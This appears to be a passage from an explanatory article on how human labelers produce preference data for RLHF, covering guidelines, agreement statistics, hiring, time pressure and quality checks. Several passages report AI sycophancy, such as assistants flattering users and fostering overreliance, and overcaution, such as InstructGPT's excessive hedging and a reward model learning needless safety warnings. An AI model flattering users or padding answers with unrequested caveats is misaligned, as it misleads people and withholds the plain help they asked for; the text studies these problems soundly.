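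These questionnaires measure how sycophantic a response seems, not whether its agreement is deserved. Yu and Rau ask whether the response matched the reader's point of view, and Rehani and colleagues ask whether the chatbot questioned the user's assumptions. A chatbot that agrees with a correct user would score as more sycophantic on both items.

Quiet agreement is harder to catch, especially for the user. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices fixed faulty machine-learning code with an AI assistant. Those with a highly sycophantic assistant relied on it too much and did poorly, yet most participants said they hadn't noticed the sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that ChatGPT users detected sycophancy by noticing stock praise such as "Perfect", or by checking answers against books, search engines and other models.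 A labeler can spot the praise at a glance, but has to know or look up the answer to tell whether the model should have disagreed.

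## Written guidelines: what they can settle and what they leave open

A developer can try to settle cases like the sertraline warning with a written guideline. If the developer tells labelers to mark down any warning the user didn't ask for, most of them will probably judge the response the same way. But they will then be reporting the developer's view of warnings, which may differ from their own.

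Whether that is a problem depends on what the labels are for. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of guideline. Under a descriptive guideline, labelers give their own opinions, while under a prescriptive one they apply a standard someone else wrote, even if they disagree with it.

The researchers compared the two approaches on 200 tweets, chosen because three earlier labelers had split two to one on each. They randomly divided 60 UK crowdworkers into three groups of 20, and everyone labelled every tweet as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa in the table is a version of kappa for more than two labelers.

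| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question about criteria, with a detailed guideline | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The middle row is the most useful for developers. Its labelers had a reasonable definition (a post is hate speech if it is abusive and targets a protected group or its members), yet they agreed with each other no more than people who were giving their own opinions. The two groups also didn't differ systematically in which posts divided them. Röttger and colleagues conclude that people with little instruction tend to fall back on their own views, even when the question sounds objective.

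The rise to 0.78 is impressive on tweets chosen for being contentious. The figures imply that each group used one of its two labels for roughly 80% of its judgments, so the rise isn't an effect of one label becoming rarer. But high agreement doesn't show that the standard is good, because labelers can agree just as well on a bad one. The task was also simpler than most preference labelling, since labelers answered one yes/no question about a text of at most 140 characters.

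Descriptive labels are good for finding out what people think, for example which groups find a comment offensive, or how many users would object to a model's reply. This requires many labelers from the right population, and a majority vote would discard the differences between them that the developer wanted to measure. Real differences of opinion are also hard to tell from slips, because the guidelines don't define any label as wrong.

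Prescriptive labels are good for training a model to follow one policy. Any disagreement is then a fault to fix, because either a labeler misapplied the guideline or the guideline was unclear. Coyne similarly treats high agreement as a sign of quality when labelers are applying the designers' standard or reporting a fact, but sees no reason to expect it from people who represent a divided public.

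The wording of a question can show labelers whether to apply the designers' standard or provide evidence about the public's views. Coyne suggests "Which best fits company policy?" for the first and "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" for the second. Labelers could read a question like "Is this response harmful?" either way.

### Three guidelines from 2022

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each described their instructions to labelers in 2022, and they had made quite different choices.

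| | InstructGPT, final evaluation | Anthropic's assistant | DeepMind's Sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | A paragraph each on "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" | Largely the labeler's own idea of "helpful" or "harmful" | 23 short rules that each make sense alone |
| Priorities | Truth and harmlessness usually come first | Separate tasks for helpfulness and harm | Separate answers for each rule |
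| Examples | Sample behaviours under each definition | Conversations with comments on possible replies | Exceptions written into some rules |
| Room for doubt | Ties | Buttons near the middle of the scale | "Unsure" |

All three let labelers express doubt, but the researchers mostly set those answers aside. OpenAI dropped ties when training its reward model, Anthropic left out comparisons with the weakest available preference, and DeepMind discarded "unsure" ratings when measuring agreement. When a labeler reports a close call, that answer may therefore have no effect on the model.

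#### InstructGPT: two orders of priority

Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but to put truth and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Suppose a café owner asks for five reviews in the voices of happy customers. Response A contains the reviews, while response B is a refusal with a draft of a card inviting real customers to leave reviews. A labeler would choose A under the training instructions but probably B under the evaluation instructions.

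The evaluation order reflected the researchers' stated priorities. Using that order in training would have meant deciding when a model should refuse. They left that for later work, partly because acceptable risk depends on the application and partly because a model might learn to refuse innocent requests. The finished models followed most harmful instructions. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

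Even the evaluation order had an exception. Labelers were to choose the more helpful response if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice. A labeler who thinks five fake café reviews do only slight harm could use this exception to choose A. If the responses were harmful in different ways, labelers had to judge which was more likely to harm an end user, and mark a tie if that was unclear.

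Ouyang and colleagues first asked labelers whether a response was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because labelers had to speculate too much about how someone would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the response contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

In a survey, all 19 labelers who replied agreed that the instructions made clear what they had to do. Yet the labelers who produced the training data disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons. Labelers can all find an instruction clear and still interpret it differently, so asking them whether they understood it is a weak test of understanding.

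At least one set of instructions also contained a mistake. In a toxicity test, labelers had to rate how naturally a response continued the user's text. The instructions gave a scale from 0 to 2 but then described points 1, 4 and 7. They later gave 2 as the score for a plausible continuation, which would be close to the worst score on a seven-point scale.

A guideline can also succeed too well. The researchers had asked labelers to reward humility about uncertain matters, and they suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged so much. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. (The pumpkin would almost certainly explode.)

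#### Anthropic: the labeler's own reading

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a looser approach. Anthropic largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller, carefully checked dataset. But at one stage, about 20 people supplied some 80% of the data. Crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers agreed on only about 63% of choices.

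Crowdworkers held their own conversations with the model and picked one of two responses at each turn. In one task they asked for help and chose the more helpful response. In the other they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful one. Separating the tasks spared them from weighing help against harm, but each conversation continued from the chosen response, so the provoked conversations kept getting more harmful. The researchers believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they recommend having people choose the better response in both tasks.

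Anthropic also gave its crowdworkers some guidance, telling them that "lying isn't helpful" and showing them worked examples. In one, a user asks how to introduce a new dog to the family cat. The comments criticise a friendly reply that only asks for a description of the pets, a reply with made-up statistics, and one in which the model claims to have a son who knows about animals. Anthropic's researchers also discussed hard cases with regular workers on Slack. Coyne objects that this dilutes the crowdworkers' independent judgment, though he accepts it may have been necessary.

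The instruction about lying had limited success. Crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken web links, even though the advanced instructions told them to be suspicious of links. A guideline can't ensure that labelers take the time to click on links.

#### Sparrow: one rule at a time

DeepMind's Sparrow was a chatbot that could look up evidence on the web. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) broke good conduct for Sparrow down into rules such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". Another rule banned financial advice but allowed answers to general questions about investment.

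In one task, people chose the best of several responses. In another, they received a single rule, tried to make the model break it and then judged whether it had. The researchers trained separate reward models on the preferences and the rule judgments and combined their scores later, so the labelers did not have to decide how much a broken rule should count against a useful answer.

To test whether specific rules helped, Glaese and colleagues collected 1,078 conversations and had people judge them again, both against specific harm rules and against one general rule not to make harmful statements. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.53 on whether the model had broken any specific rule and 0.37 for the general rule. The 0.53 slightly overstates agreement, because two people who thought the model had broken different rules still counted as agreeing.

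The specific rules also directed people's attention. Those trying to provoke any kind of harm seldom thought to ask for financial advice, even though their instructions listed it. But at least 19 of the conversations aimed at the general rule, or between 3% and 4%, contained dangerous information or misinformation that no specific rule covered. The researchers suggest keeping a general rule to catch such cases and identify missing rules.

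Rule-by-rule labels also seemed easier for a model to learn from. Glaese and colleagues trained one classifier to judge individual rules and another to judge only whether a conversation was unsafe. They measured how often each gave a conversation with a violation a higher score than one without. The rule-by-rule classifier did so 85% of the time and the general one 77%. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%. The researchers also built the two classifiers differently, so the rules may not explain all of the difference in results.

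More rules mean more work, and Glaese and colleagues gave each person at most five to judge per conversation in this test. The researchers also disagreed on how to apply the written rules. When a user asked for help finding a boyfriend, Sparrow remarked that it was "clearly not a male". One researcher thought the reply assumed that the user was a woman, and another corrected this reading. A third then asked whether the remark implied that Sparrow itself was female.

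Some problems appear only across many responses. A chatbot that hardly ever mentions women when asked about notable scientists may never break a rule against stereotypes, and a labeler who judges one conversation at a time has no way to notice the pattern.

### Behaviour documents, rubrics and the Surge AI guidance

Some developers now publish long documents on how their models should behave. When OpenAI released the first draft of its specification in May 2024, it said it intended to use the document as a guideline for the researchers and labelers who produce RLHF data. Publishing the standard lets outsiders criticise it, which Röttger and colleagues count as a main advantage of prescriptive labelling. But labelers given an instruction such as "don't be sycophantic" must still decide whether a particular compliment is flattery. Companies therefore also write narrower guides for individual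 projects, such as Google's tone rules for Mint.

A rubric is narrower still, since it lists what to look for in responses to one task. A rubric for the eviction question might give three points for explaining that the landlord needs a court order, two for mentioning that the law varies, and one for naming a local advice line. Contrary Research, which publishes research for investors, describes the rubrics written by experts at the data-labelling company Surge AI as scorecards for AI performance.

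Whoever writes a rubric makes most of the judgments before anyone reads a response. They decide, for example, that a court order matters more than sympathy, and the person or model doing the scoring only checks the response against those criteria. The rubric leaves a clear record of why a response won, but qualities it omits don't count toward the score. This may be one reason the attorneys in *JudgmentBench* did worse with detailed criteria than when they compared two pieces of work.

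Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) describes a longer safety guideline, an 83-page Google Doc accidentally left open to anyone with the link. Surge hires contractors to train chatbots, and its clients include Google and OpenAI. Much of the guidance Inc. describes pairs similar requests.

| The chatbot should refuse | The chatbot may answer |
|---|---|
| "how do I break into an office building?" | "how do people break into office buildings?", in general terms |
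| Instructions for making a 3D gun | How manufacturers make guns, and how weapons compare |
| An essay claiming that all gay people push an "agenda" | A request for a joke about gay people, if the joke isn't insulting |

Pairs like these show labelers where the line is better than a definition would. But the first pair would be an odd way to detect bad intentions, because a burglar can easily write "people" instead of "I", and an employee who has locked themselves out would naturally write "I". It makes more sense as a rule about how much detail a response may contain, which labelers can see, unlike the user's intentions. Labelers still have to decide when an explanation stops being general. The permitted answer, for example, mentions looking for unsecured entrances, which is also practical advice.

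The guidance seems stricter on medicine. It bans all medical advice and supplies a disclaimer that refers the user to a professional. A labeler still has to decide whether telling a user how long sertraline takes to leave the body counts as advice or information.

Surge also told labelers that if they marked a response as unsafe but personally thought it was fine, they might be "misreading the rules or overthinking it". The guideline is prescriptive, but this advice makes a labeler's own opinion a reason to doubt an "unsafe" label. Inc. quotes no matching advice for a labeler who is uneasy about a "safe" one. This difference fits the purpose of the update, which was mostly to let chatbots do more.

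A Surge spokesperson told Inc. that the document was several years old and purely for internal research. It was last updated in July 2024, a year before Inc.'s report. Inc. doesn't say which clients' models, if any, the contractors trained under these rules.

### One instruction, revised three times

Teams usually improve a guideline through trial runs. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes the normal procedure, in which several people label the same texts, and the team measures their agreement and rewrites the parts of the guideline that caused confusion. In the following invented example, a developer starts with "Prefer the more helpful response" and revises it each time labelers disagree about a case.

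| Instruction in force | Request that divides the labelers | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "Prefer the more helpful response." | Cut this cover letter to 100 words | 96 words, but without the applicant's best example | 130 words, and a much better letter |
| Revision 1 adds: "If the user sets a limit, a response that keeps it beats one that doesn't." | "Yes or no: can I eat chicken that's been in the fridge for four days?" | "Yes." | "Yes if it was cooked, no if it was raw." |
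| Revision 2 adds: "unless the user could come to harm without the extra words." | "Just the number: how hot should the oil be for doughnuts?" | "180°C" | "180°C. Never leave hot oil unattended or put water on an oil fire." |
| Revision 3 changes the exception to: "unless the short answer would be wrong for some people who might ask." | "Just the number: how much paracetamol can an adult take in a day?" | "4 grams" | "4 grams, but less if you weigh under 50 kg or have liver disease." |

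In the first case, some labelers choose A because it does what the user asked, and others choose B because it is more likely to get the applicant an interview. The developer reasons that an online form may cut off a long letter, and writes Revision 1, which decides the case in favour of A.

The same rule makes "Yes" the right choice for the chicken, though that answer could make someone with raw chicken ill. Some labelers follow the rule and others are unwilling to. Revision 2 settles the case in favour of B but creates a problem with the doughnuts. Oil fires do injure people, so B's reminder seems to qualify, even though the user asked for a number and may find the reminder preachy. A reward model trained on such labels could learn to favour safety reminders in every recipe.

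Revision 3 handles both cases, because the right answer about chicken depends on whether it was cooked, while 180°C is a sensible temperature with or without the reminder. But with paracetamol, labelers have to decide how many exceptions are worth mentioning, since almost every medical answer is wrong for somebody. The developer could set a threshold, such as "at least one user in twenty", but labelers can't know how many users weigh under 50 kg.

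Each revision leaves less doubt than the last. But all three revisions concern requests with a limit, so they don't help labelers choose between a short legal answer and a sympathetic letter when the user hasn't asked for either. Labelers also still don't know who the user is, and no wording of the guidelines can supply that information.

Labels made under an older guideline also remain in the dataset after a revision. If labelers judged thousands of pairs under Revision 1, those labels train the reward model to prefer a bare "Yes" about the chicken, while the newer ones train it to do the opposite. Ouyang and colleagues also changed their instructions during their project. A developer can address this by recording the guideline version with each label and having people judge the affected pairs again.

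It also helps to record, for every item, which part of the guideline each labeler used, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes. If two labelers disagreed about the doughnuts, the record might show that they applied the same exception differently or that one of them overlooked it.

In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), people labelled sentences that expressed an evaluation, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the labelers were responding to open praise and blame or to something implied. They concluded that a guideline must state which of the two counts. The distinction would also matter for sarcastic praise.

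### Does more detail produce better labels?

The argument for detailed guidelines is that they make labels more consistent, so a reward model can learn the intended standard from fewer labels. The hate speech experiment and Sparrow both support the claim about consistency. In *Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines* (2025), labelers coded learners' conversations with a chatbot against three sets of guidelines. Kappa was 0.85 for task-specific guidelines with clear rules, 0.74 for guidelines that needed more interpretation, and 0.70 for guidelines written by GPT. This evidence is indirect because the sets covered different behaviour, some of which may have been easier to recognise.

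*AIR* (2025) measured how labeling instructions affect the trained model, although its labeler was also a language model. The experiment varied the labeler's instructions, then used the labels to train a model with 8 billion parameters. The scores below are averages over five public tests.

| Instructions to the AI judge | Average score of the trained model |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 34.03 |
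| Score each response alone, with no guideline | 42.66 |
| Compare two responses, with no guideline | 41.70 |
| Compare, with a guideline | 41.19 |
| Compare and explain, with no guideline | 40.74 |
| Compare and explain, with a guideline | 41.93 |

Adding a guideline lowered the score by 0.5 points when the judge gave only a verdict, and raised it by 1.2 when the judge also gave an explanation. Both changes are small compared with the gain of roughly 7 to 9 points from training on any of these labels. A guideline might help a capable judge model less than it would help a new labeler, because the model's training may already cover what makes a response useful. The tests also measured general ability, so they wouldn't show whether the trained model had learned a particular policy from the guideline, such as leaving oil-fire warnings out of recipes.

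### Whose preferences the labels express

Detailed guidelines raise agreement, but critics can still object that this agreement hides what labelers think. If labelers follow the doughnut rule, their labels show what the guideline's author thinks about safety reminders, though many of the labelers may like such reminders. In the hate speech experiment, the labelers with the detailed guideline gave nearly the same labels, even though their views probably varied as much as those of the people asked for their opinions.

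Röttger and colleagues warn that the standard chosen by a guideline's author may disregard minority views if the people who hold them have no part in writing it. Coyne worries that a company might present its model as reflecting the judgment of experts or the public when the company's own instructions decided most cases, and so seem less responsible for the model's behaviour than it was.

Leaving a word like "helpful" undefined still imposes a standard, but an unknown one. People interpret the word differently, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, so the developer gets a mixture of standards without knowing the proportions. In Anthropic's case, a large part of that mixture came from the intuitions of about 20 prolific crowdworkers. People outside the company couldn't read those workers' standards and object to them, as they could with a published rule.

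This reply shows that a vague instruction isn't neutral, but it doesn't show that a detailed one is better. A mistake in a guideline affects every labeler who follows it, so hiring more of them won't average it out. Many labelers using the original instruction would have spotted the danger in answering "Yes" to someone with raw chicken, while those who followed Revision 1 most closely would have got it wrong. A developer who writes detailed rules therefore needs to let labelers report when a rule gives a bad result, as well as answer "unsure".

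The developer doesn't have to write the standard. Coyne describes a version of constitutional AI in which a representative group chooses the principles and a language model applies them. Trained labelers could also apply such principles, which would give the public a say in the rules without giving up consistency.

Coyne mainly recommends splitting a judgment into parts and treating each part differently. For the paracetamol question, a pharmacist could check the dose and the exceptions. A representative group of users could say whether they would want the exceptions after asking for just a number, and the developer would have no reason to push them towards agreement. Any careful labeler with the guideline at hand could judge whether response A kept to the limit.

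## Screening, time pressure and checks on labelers' work

Even a simple rule, such as a 100-word limit, helps only if labelers count the words. Whether they do depends partly on whom the developer hires and partly on how much time the job allows for each task.

### Hiring people who judge as the developer does

OpenAI's researchers chose InstructGPT's labelers partly by comparing candidates' judgments with their own. Candidates flagged texts that might provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political ones, and ranked responses to the same prompt. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own answers on each task. Candidates also wrote responses to some delicate prompts, and the researchers wanted these to score about 6 out of 7 on average. Candidates also said for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI couldn't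 legally hire people by demographic group, so it used this question to assemble a team with varied knowledge.

The 75% cutoff is stricter than it looks, because researchers in OpenAI's earlier work on summaries agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. A candidate who just missed the cutoff may have disagreed with the researchers no more often than the researchers disagreed with each other, though the screening items may have been easier.

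Selecting labelers who agree with the researchers also narrows whose judgment the labels record. Suppose a screening test has 20 comparisons, and in 12 of them one response is clearly better and everybody picks it. The other eight pair a brief response with a fuller one, and the researchers prefer brief responses. Candidates who share that preference match the researchers on all 20, while those who prefer fuller responses match on only 12 (60%) and fail.

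If the applicants were evenly split, two picked at random would agree on 80% of the comparisons, on average, while two of the people hired would agree on all of them. Agreement rises only because the test has removed the people who like fuller responses. The labels on the 12 clear cases are the same as before, so the higher agreement isn't evidence of better quality. The reward model will learn to favor shorter responses as if nobody disagreed, which is a problem if the developer wanted to know what users like, but not if the guideline calls for brevity.

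InstructGPT's figures don't show this. The labelers hired without a screening test agreed with each other slightly more often than the screened ones, and also clearly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. But both groups came from the same two companies, so they may have been similar before the screening.

A developer can instead test for attention, using comparisons where taste hardly matters. Lyu and colleagues gave 50 people ten pairs in which one response was clearly better, and required at least nine correct answers. Someone guessing at random would pass about 1% of the time. The researchers hired 16 people, all native English speakers with degrees. On the real comparisons, each labeler's verdict matched the majority of the other three labelers only 67% of the time. An easy test can show that people read the responses and understand the task, but they may still often disagree on harder cases.

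### Time allowed and time needed

Workers' own accounts suggest that many have too little time. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025) draws on a survey of 160 US data workers, 15 of whom also gave interviews. The union, which is part of the Communications Workers of America, produced the report with TechEquity, an advocacy group. They recruited people through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted those with complaints. The respondents also included search raters and content writers, so the survey's percentages don't describe preference labelers in general.

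Of those surveyed, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of them felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. One worker checked facts all day, with five minutes for each task. A former Outlier worker described having five minutes to read, grade and comment on an essay-length text.

Lyu and colleagues' labelers took about 180 seconds per comparison on average, with a standard deviation of 79 seconds. If their times followed a bell curve, only about 6% of comparisons would have taken more than five minutes, so five minutes is enough for many ordinary comparisons. It is much less likely to be enough for fact-checking, because just reading 1,250 words at 250 words a minute takes the full five minutes.

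Using an average as a time limit also tends to cut short the comparisons where extra time is most useful. If Lyu and colleagues had stopped their labelers at 180 seconds, they would have cut short roughly half of the comparisons, mainly those with long responses or claims that needed checking. A labeler in a hurry may judge by length, tone and formatting instead of checking the facts.

Pay can add to the time pressure. A worker at Telus, a company that supplies raters to Google, described having five minutes to review a video that could last three hours, with no pay for any extra time. On some Outlier projects, workers lost all their pay for a task if they ran out of time. One such task gave them two hours to provoke a model into misbehaving. A worker with ten minutes left would have a strong reason to report a borderline response as a violation, although AWU-CWA and TechEquity didn't measure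 whether this happened.

Conditions vary a lot, even on one platform. In Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025), an Outlier worker described rating real chats in 30-minute blocks and looking up scientific and mathematical claims. InstructGPT's labelers could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, and 17 of the 19 who answered OpenAI's survey agreed that their pay was fair. The survey was anonymous, but they may still have answered more favorably because OpenAI was asking.

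### Unclear criteria and missing expertise

Even labelers who have enough time may not know what the company wants. In the union's survey, 14% of respondents found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear, while 36% found them very unclear. Only 15% thought their training was highly effective. One fact checker described three or four revisions of the instructions in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of unusable work.

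In the same report, 46% of respondents said that several times a week or more they were assigned tasks for which they lacked adequate training. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's headline figure, that 87% are "regularly" assigned such tasks, is misleading because it seems to include everyone except the 13% who answered "never".

Some companies also ask people to judge subjects they don't know. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, from December 2024, describes a rule change at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company whose contractors rate Gemini's responses. The contractors could previously skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked. Under the new rule, they had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest.

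Google replied that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but help it measure how well its systems work. That is a reasonable defence if the form records style and accuracy separately. If the form has only one overall score, a labeler who knows no pharmacology may give full marks to a clear, well-organised answer with the wrong dose. The note would warn a developer about the score only if someone read it before using the data.

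Labelers who fear for their jobs may be reluctant to slow down or object. Citing a WIRED investigation, Goreja (2025) reports in *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* that the cuts came without warning and that some workers feared they were training an AI system to replace them. GlobalLogic paid its own specialist raters $28 to $32 an hour, while subcontractors' workers got $18 to $22 for the same work. Google responded that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, as the employers, were responsible for working conditions. In the union's interviews, a rater recalled a manager warning a team to get its times down or lose its jobs, because the company hadn't yet won the project.

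### What the usual checks can detect

Companies check labels in several ways, and each catches a different kind of bad work.

| Check | How it works | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention item | The company plants an instruction or an absurd response among ordinary tasks | People who aren't reading | Poor judgment by people who are |
| Item with a known answer | The company has already settled which response is better | Random choices and misunderstood rules | Errors on hard cases, and errors in the company's own answer |
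| Second reviewer | Another person examines the label and any written reasons | Overlooked errors and misapplied rules | Whatever the reviewer doesn't know either |
| Consensus score | Software compares each labeler's choices with other people's choices on the same items | Labelers who are much less careful than the rest | Mistakes that most labelers share |

Items with known answers are good at catching labelers who never read the responses, but less good at catching those who sometimes don't. With a pass mark of nine out of ten, as in Lyu and colleagues' test, a labeler who knows the right answers but gets tired and guesses on half of the items will still pass 24% of the time. A careful labeler who gets each item right 95% of the time will fail 9% of the time. A longer test would separate the two better, but the company pays for every added item and learns nothing new about the responses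 from it.

Such items also tend to be easy, because the answer to a difficult item is hard to settle. A Telus worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company scored workers weekly on quality-control tasks but trained them only for simple cases.

A second reviewer can handle harder cases if the company picks someone qualified. One former Outlier worker with expertise in business said they had lost marks to a reviewer with no business expertise. The worker also said that managers often advised people to raise their average by doing more good work instead of appealing.

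Checks are also less useful when labelers don't learn what they did wrong. Several workers described rejections or suspensions without an explanation, and 31% of those surveyed had been suspended, usually without pay. Platforms have a reason to withhold explanations, because cheats could use them to avoid detection. But without an explanation, an honest labeler who has misread a rule will probably misread it again.

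### When the majority is wrong

Consensus scores are attractive because nobody has to decide the right answer in advance. But they require several labels per item, and OpenAI collected only one label for most of InstructGPT's comparisons to save money. They can also penalise a labeler who is the only one to understand an unusual case.

Suppose a user writes, "My German colleague wants to meet *um halb sieben*. When should I be there?" Response A answers 6:30 and response B answers 7:30. The phrase literally means "at half seven", which in Britain is 7:30, but in German it means halfway to seven, or 6:30. Of five British labelers, four know no German and choose B. The fifth knows the phrase and chooses A.

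The consensus score counts the fifth labeler as wrong and the other four as right. If the developer also trains on the majority's choice, the reward model learns to favour the answer that makes the user an hour late.

A few such cases can decide who keeps the job. Imagine 100 comparisons in which the majority is right 95 times. A labeler who is right every time gets a consensus score of 95%, while one who shares all of the majority's mistakes gets 100%. A GlobalLogic worker in the union's report had to reach 97% accuracy. If a company measured accuracy by consensus and set that threshold, it would drop the better labeler and keep the worse one. (The report doesn't explain how GlobalLogic measured it.)

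After a few penalties, the labeler who knows German may start choosing what the others are likely to choose. This makes the labels less accurate but raises the consensus score, which measures only agreement.

The kind of task affects the score too. Lyu and colleagues' labelers matched the majority of the others on 74.3% of comparisons that involved reasoning about numerical data, but on only 59.5% of those about open questions. A labeler who mostly receives open questions would therefore look worse than an equally careful colleague who mostly receives numerical ones. Companies should at least compare people on the same kind of item. Better still, when one labeler disagrees with the rest, they could read that labeler's explanation and have someone who knows the subject make the final decision.

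### Labelers who use AI or mislabel on purpose

Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One admitted using it and shared what they presented as their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which had hired two of the three, said that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

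Labelers' use of AI is a problem because the developer is paying for human judgment and may get another model's output instead. It is also hard to catch with the usual checks, because a capable model will pass most attention tests and correctly answer most questions with known answers. If several labelers consult the same model, they will tend to agree, so their consensus scores may improve.

Some of OpenAI's contractors review other contractors' work. Cox quotes a document that forbids these reviewers to use GPTZero or any other AI detector because such tools "are not reliable". They also can't use AI themselves, including Grammarly and AI translation. They look for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and must judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue. They must not tell a contractor why they suspect AI, so that contractors don't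 learn what to hide.

These signs are most useful when contractors write critiques or prompts. A click on "A is better" contains no wording or punctuation, so the reviewer can check little except how long the labeler took.

Reviewers can also be wrong. Suppose 500 of 10,000 contractors use AI, and reviewers suspect 80% of those 500 and 5% of the rest. They would suspect 400 people who used AI and 475 who didn't. An honest contractor who writes quickly and formally would find it hard to answer an accusation that nobody is allowed to explain.

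A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random without paying attention or deliberately picked the worst response to sabotage the training. Known-answer items should catch both habits quickly, since a labeler choosing at random between two responses would be wrong about half the time, and one deliberately choosing the worse response would be wrong nearly every time. If the contractor did this for long, the companies may have planted few such items, or the contractor may have recognised them.

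Cox's interviews are good evidence that some contractors use AI despite the rules and that companies dismiss people for it. The evidence for sabotage is one anonymous person's claim, and Cox doesn't link that person's labels to OpenAI. It is unknown how common either practice is. One contractor said that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands, and an internal document mentioned projects with more than ten thousand contractors, but neither gives a rate. A count of dismissals would leave out contractors who weren't caught and might include some who were innocent. It is also unclear how many of the dismissed contractors were choosing between responses rather than writing text, and whether anyone removed their work from the training data.

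The fourth contractor doubted that the sabotage made much difference, because hundreds of others were also rating. That is plausible when several people judge each pair and can outvote the saboteur. Outvoting is impossible when each pair gets only one label, though Wu's experiment with reversed labels suggests that a reward model can tolerate a fair number of random errors. The damage would also depend on how much of the data the saboteur supplies. When about 20 people supplied some 80% of Anthropic's data, each contributed about 4% on average, so a saboteur among them could have reversed about one label in 25.

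## Disagreement between labelers: how large it is and what training does with it

Honest, attentive labelers also disagree with each other. It is hard to say how often, because researchers have measured agreement on different tasks and with different statistics. Newer studies add to the figures from InstructGPT, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) had three PhD students choose the better of two Chinese responses or call a tie. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses for toxicity and four other qualities. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three people compared pairs on four fixed criteria and gave one of four verdicts, including two kinds of tie.

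| Data | Task | Labelers | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training labelers | Compare responses | From a team of about 40 | Agreement rate | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT, held-out labelers | Compare responses | A separate group | Agreement rate | 77.3% |
| MultiPref | Better response or a tie, with strength | 4 per pair | Weighted kappa | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness score for each response | 3 to 5 per pair | Weighted kappa | 0.389 |
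| Jin and colleagues | Better response or a tie | 3 on all 300 pairs | Agreement rate | 77% to 80% |
| Ali and colleagues | Toxicity on a five-point scale | About 3 per response | Krippendorff's alpha within groups such as women or conservatives | 0.33 to 0.44 |
| *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* | One of four verdicts on a pair | 3 on all 100 pairs | Cohen's kappa | 0.67 to 0.77 |
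| *PairPref* | Accept or reject a constructed pair | 2 on all 200 pairs | Agreement rate and Cohen's kappa | 99.5% and 0 |

The last row shows that two measures of the same labels can differ widely. One labeler accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199, so chance could account for all their agreement. These labelers may have been excellent, but one rejection in 200 pairs is too few to tell whether they would agree on bad pairs.

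Allowing ties also affects measured agreement, because labelers differ in how often they call them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which compares ways of collecting experts' aesthetic judgments, one expert never called a tie and another called one on 25.7% of pairs. Two people with the same taste who differed in this way would give different labels on about a quarter of the pairs.

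Experts also used rating scales differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 out of 5, and the share of their scores at either end of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. Experts who compared pairs produced rankings closer to the group's (correlations of 0.78 to 0.92) than experts who scored items one at a time (0.71 to 0.87).

Researchers also choose which items and people to count. Nvidia reported a kappa of 0.706 for HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores after discarding ratings that were far apart. Zhang and colleagues restored the pairs that Nvidia had left out and got 0.389, though they may have calculated it on preferences rather than single scores. As for people, three PhD students interested in computer science probably have more in common than the 1,095 members of the public in Ali and colleagues' study.

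A simpler measure, which avoids some of these differences, is the share of labelers who chose an item's most popular answer, averaged over all items. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) reports it for preferences, and *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports it for tags. The last column shows what the share would be if every labeler flipped a coin.

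| Task | Labelers per item | Average majority share | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
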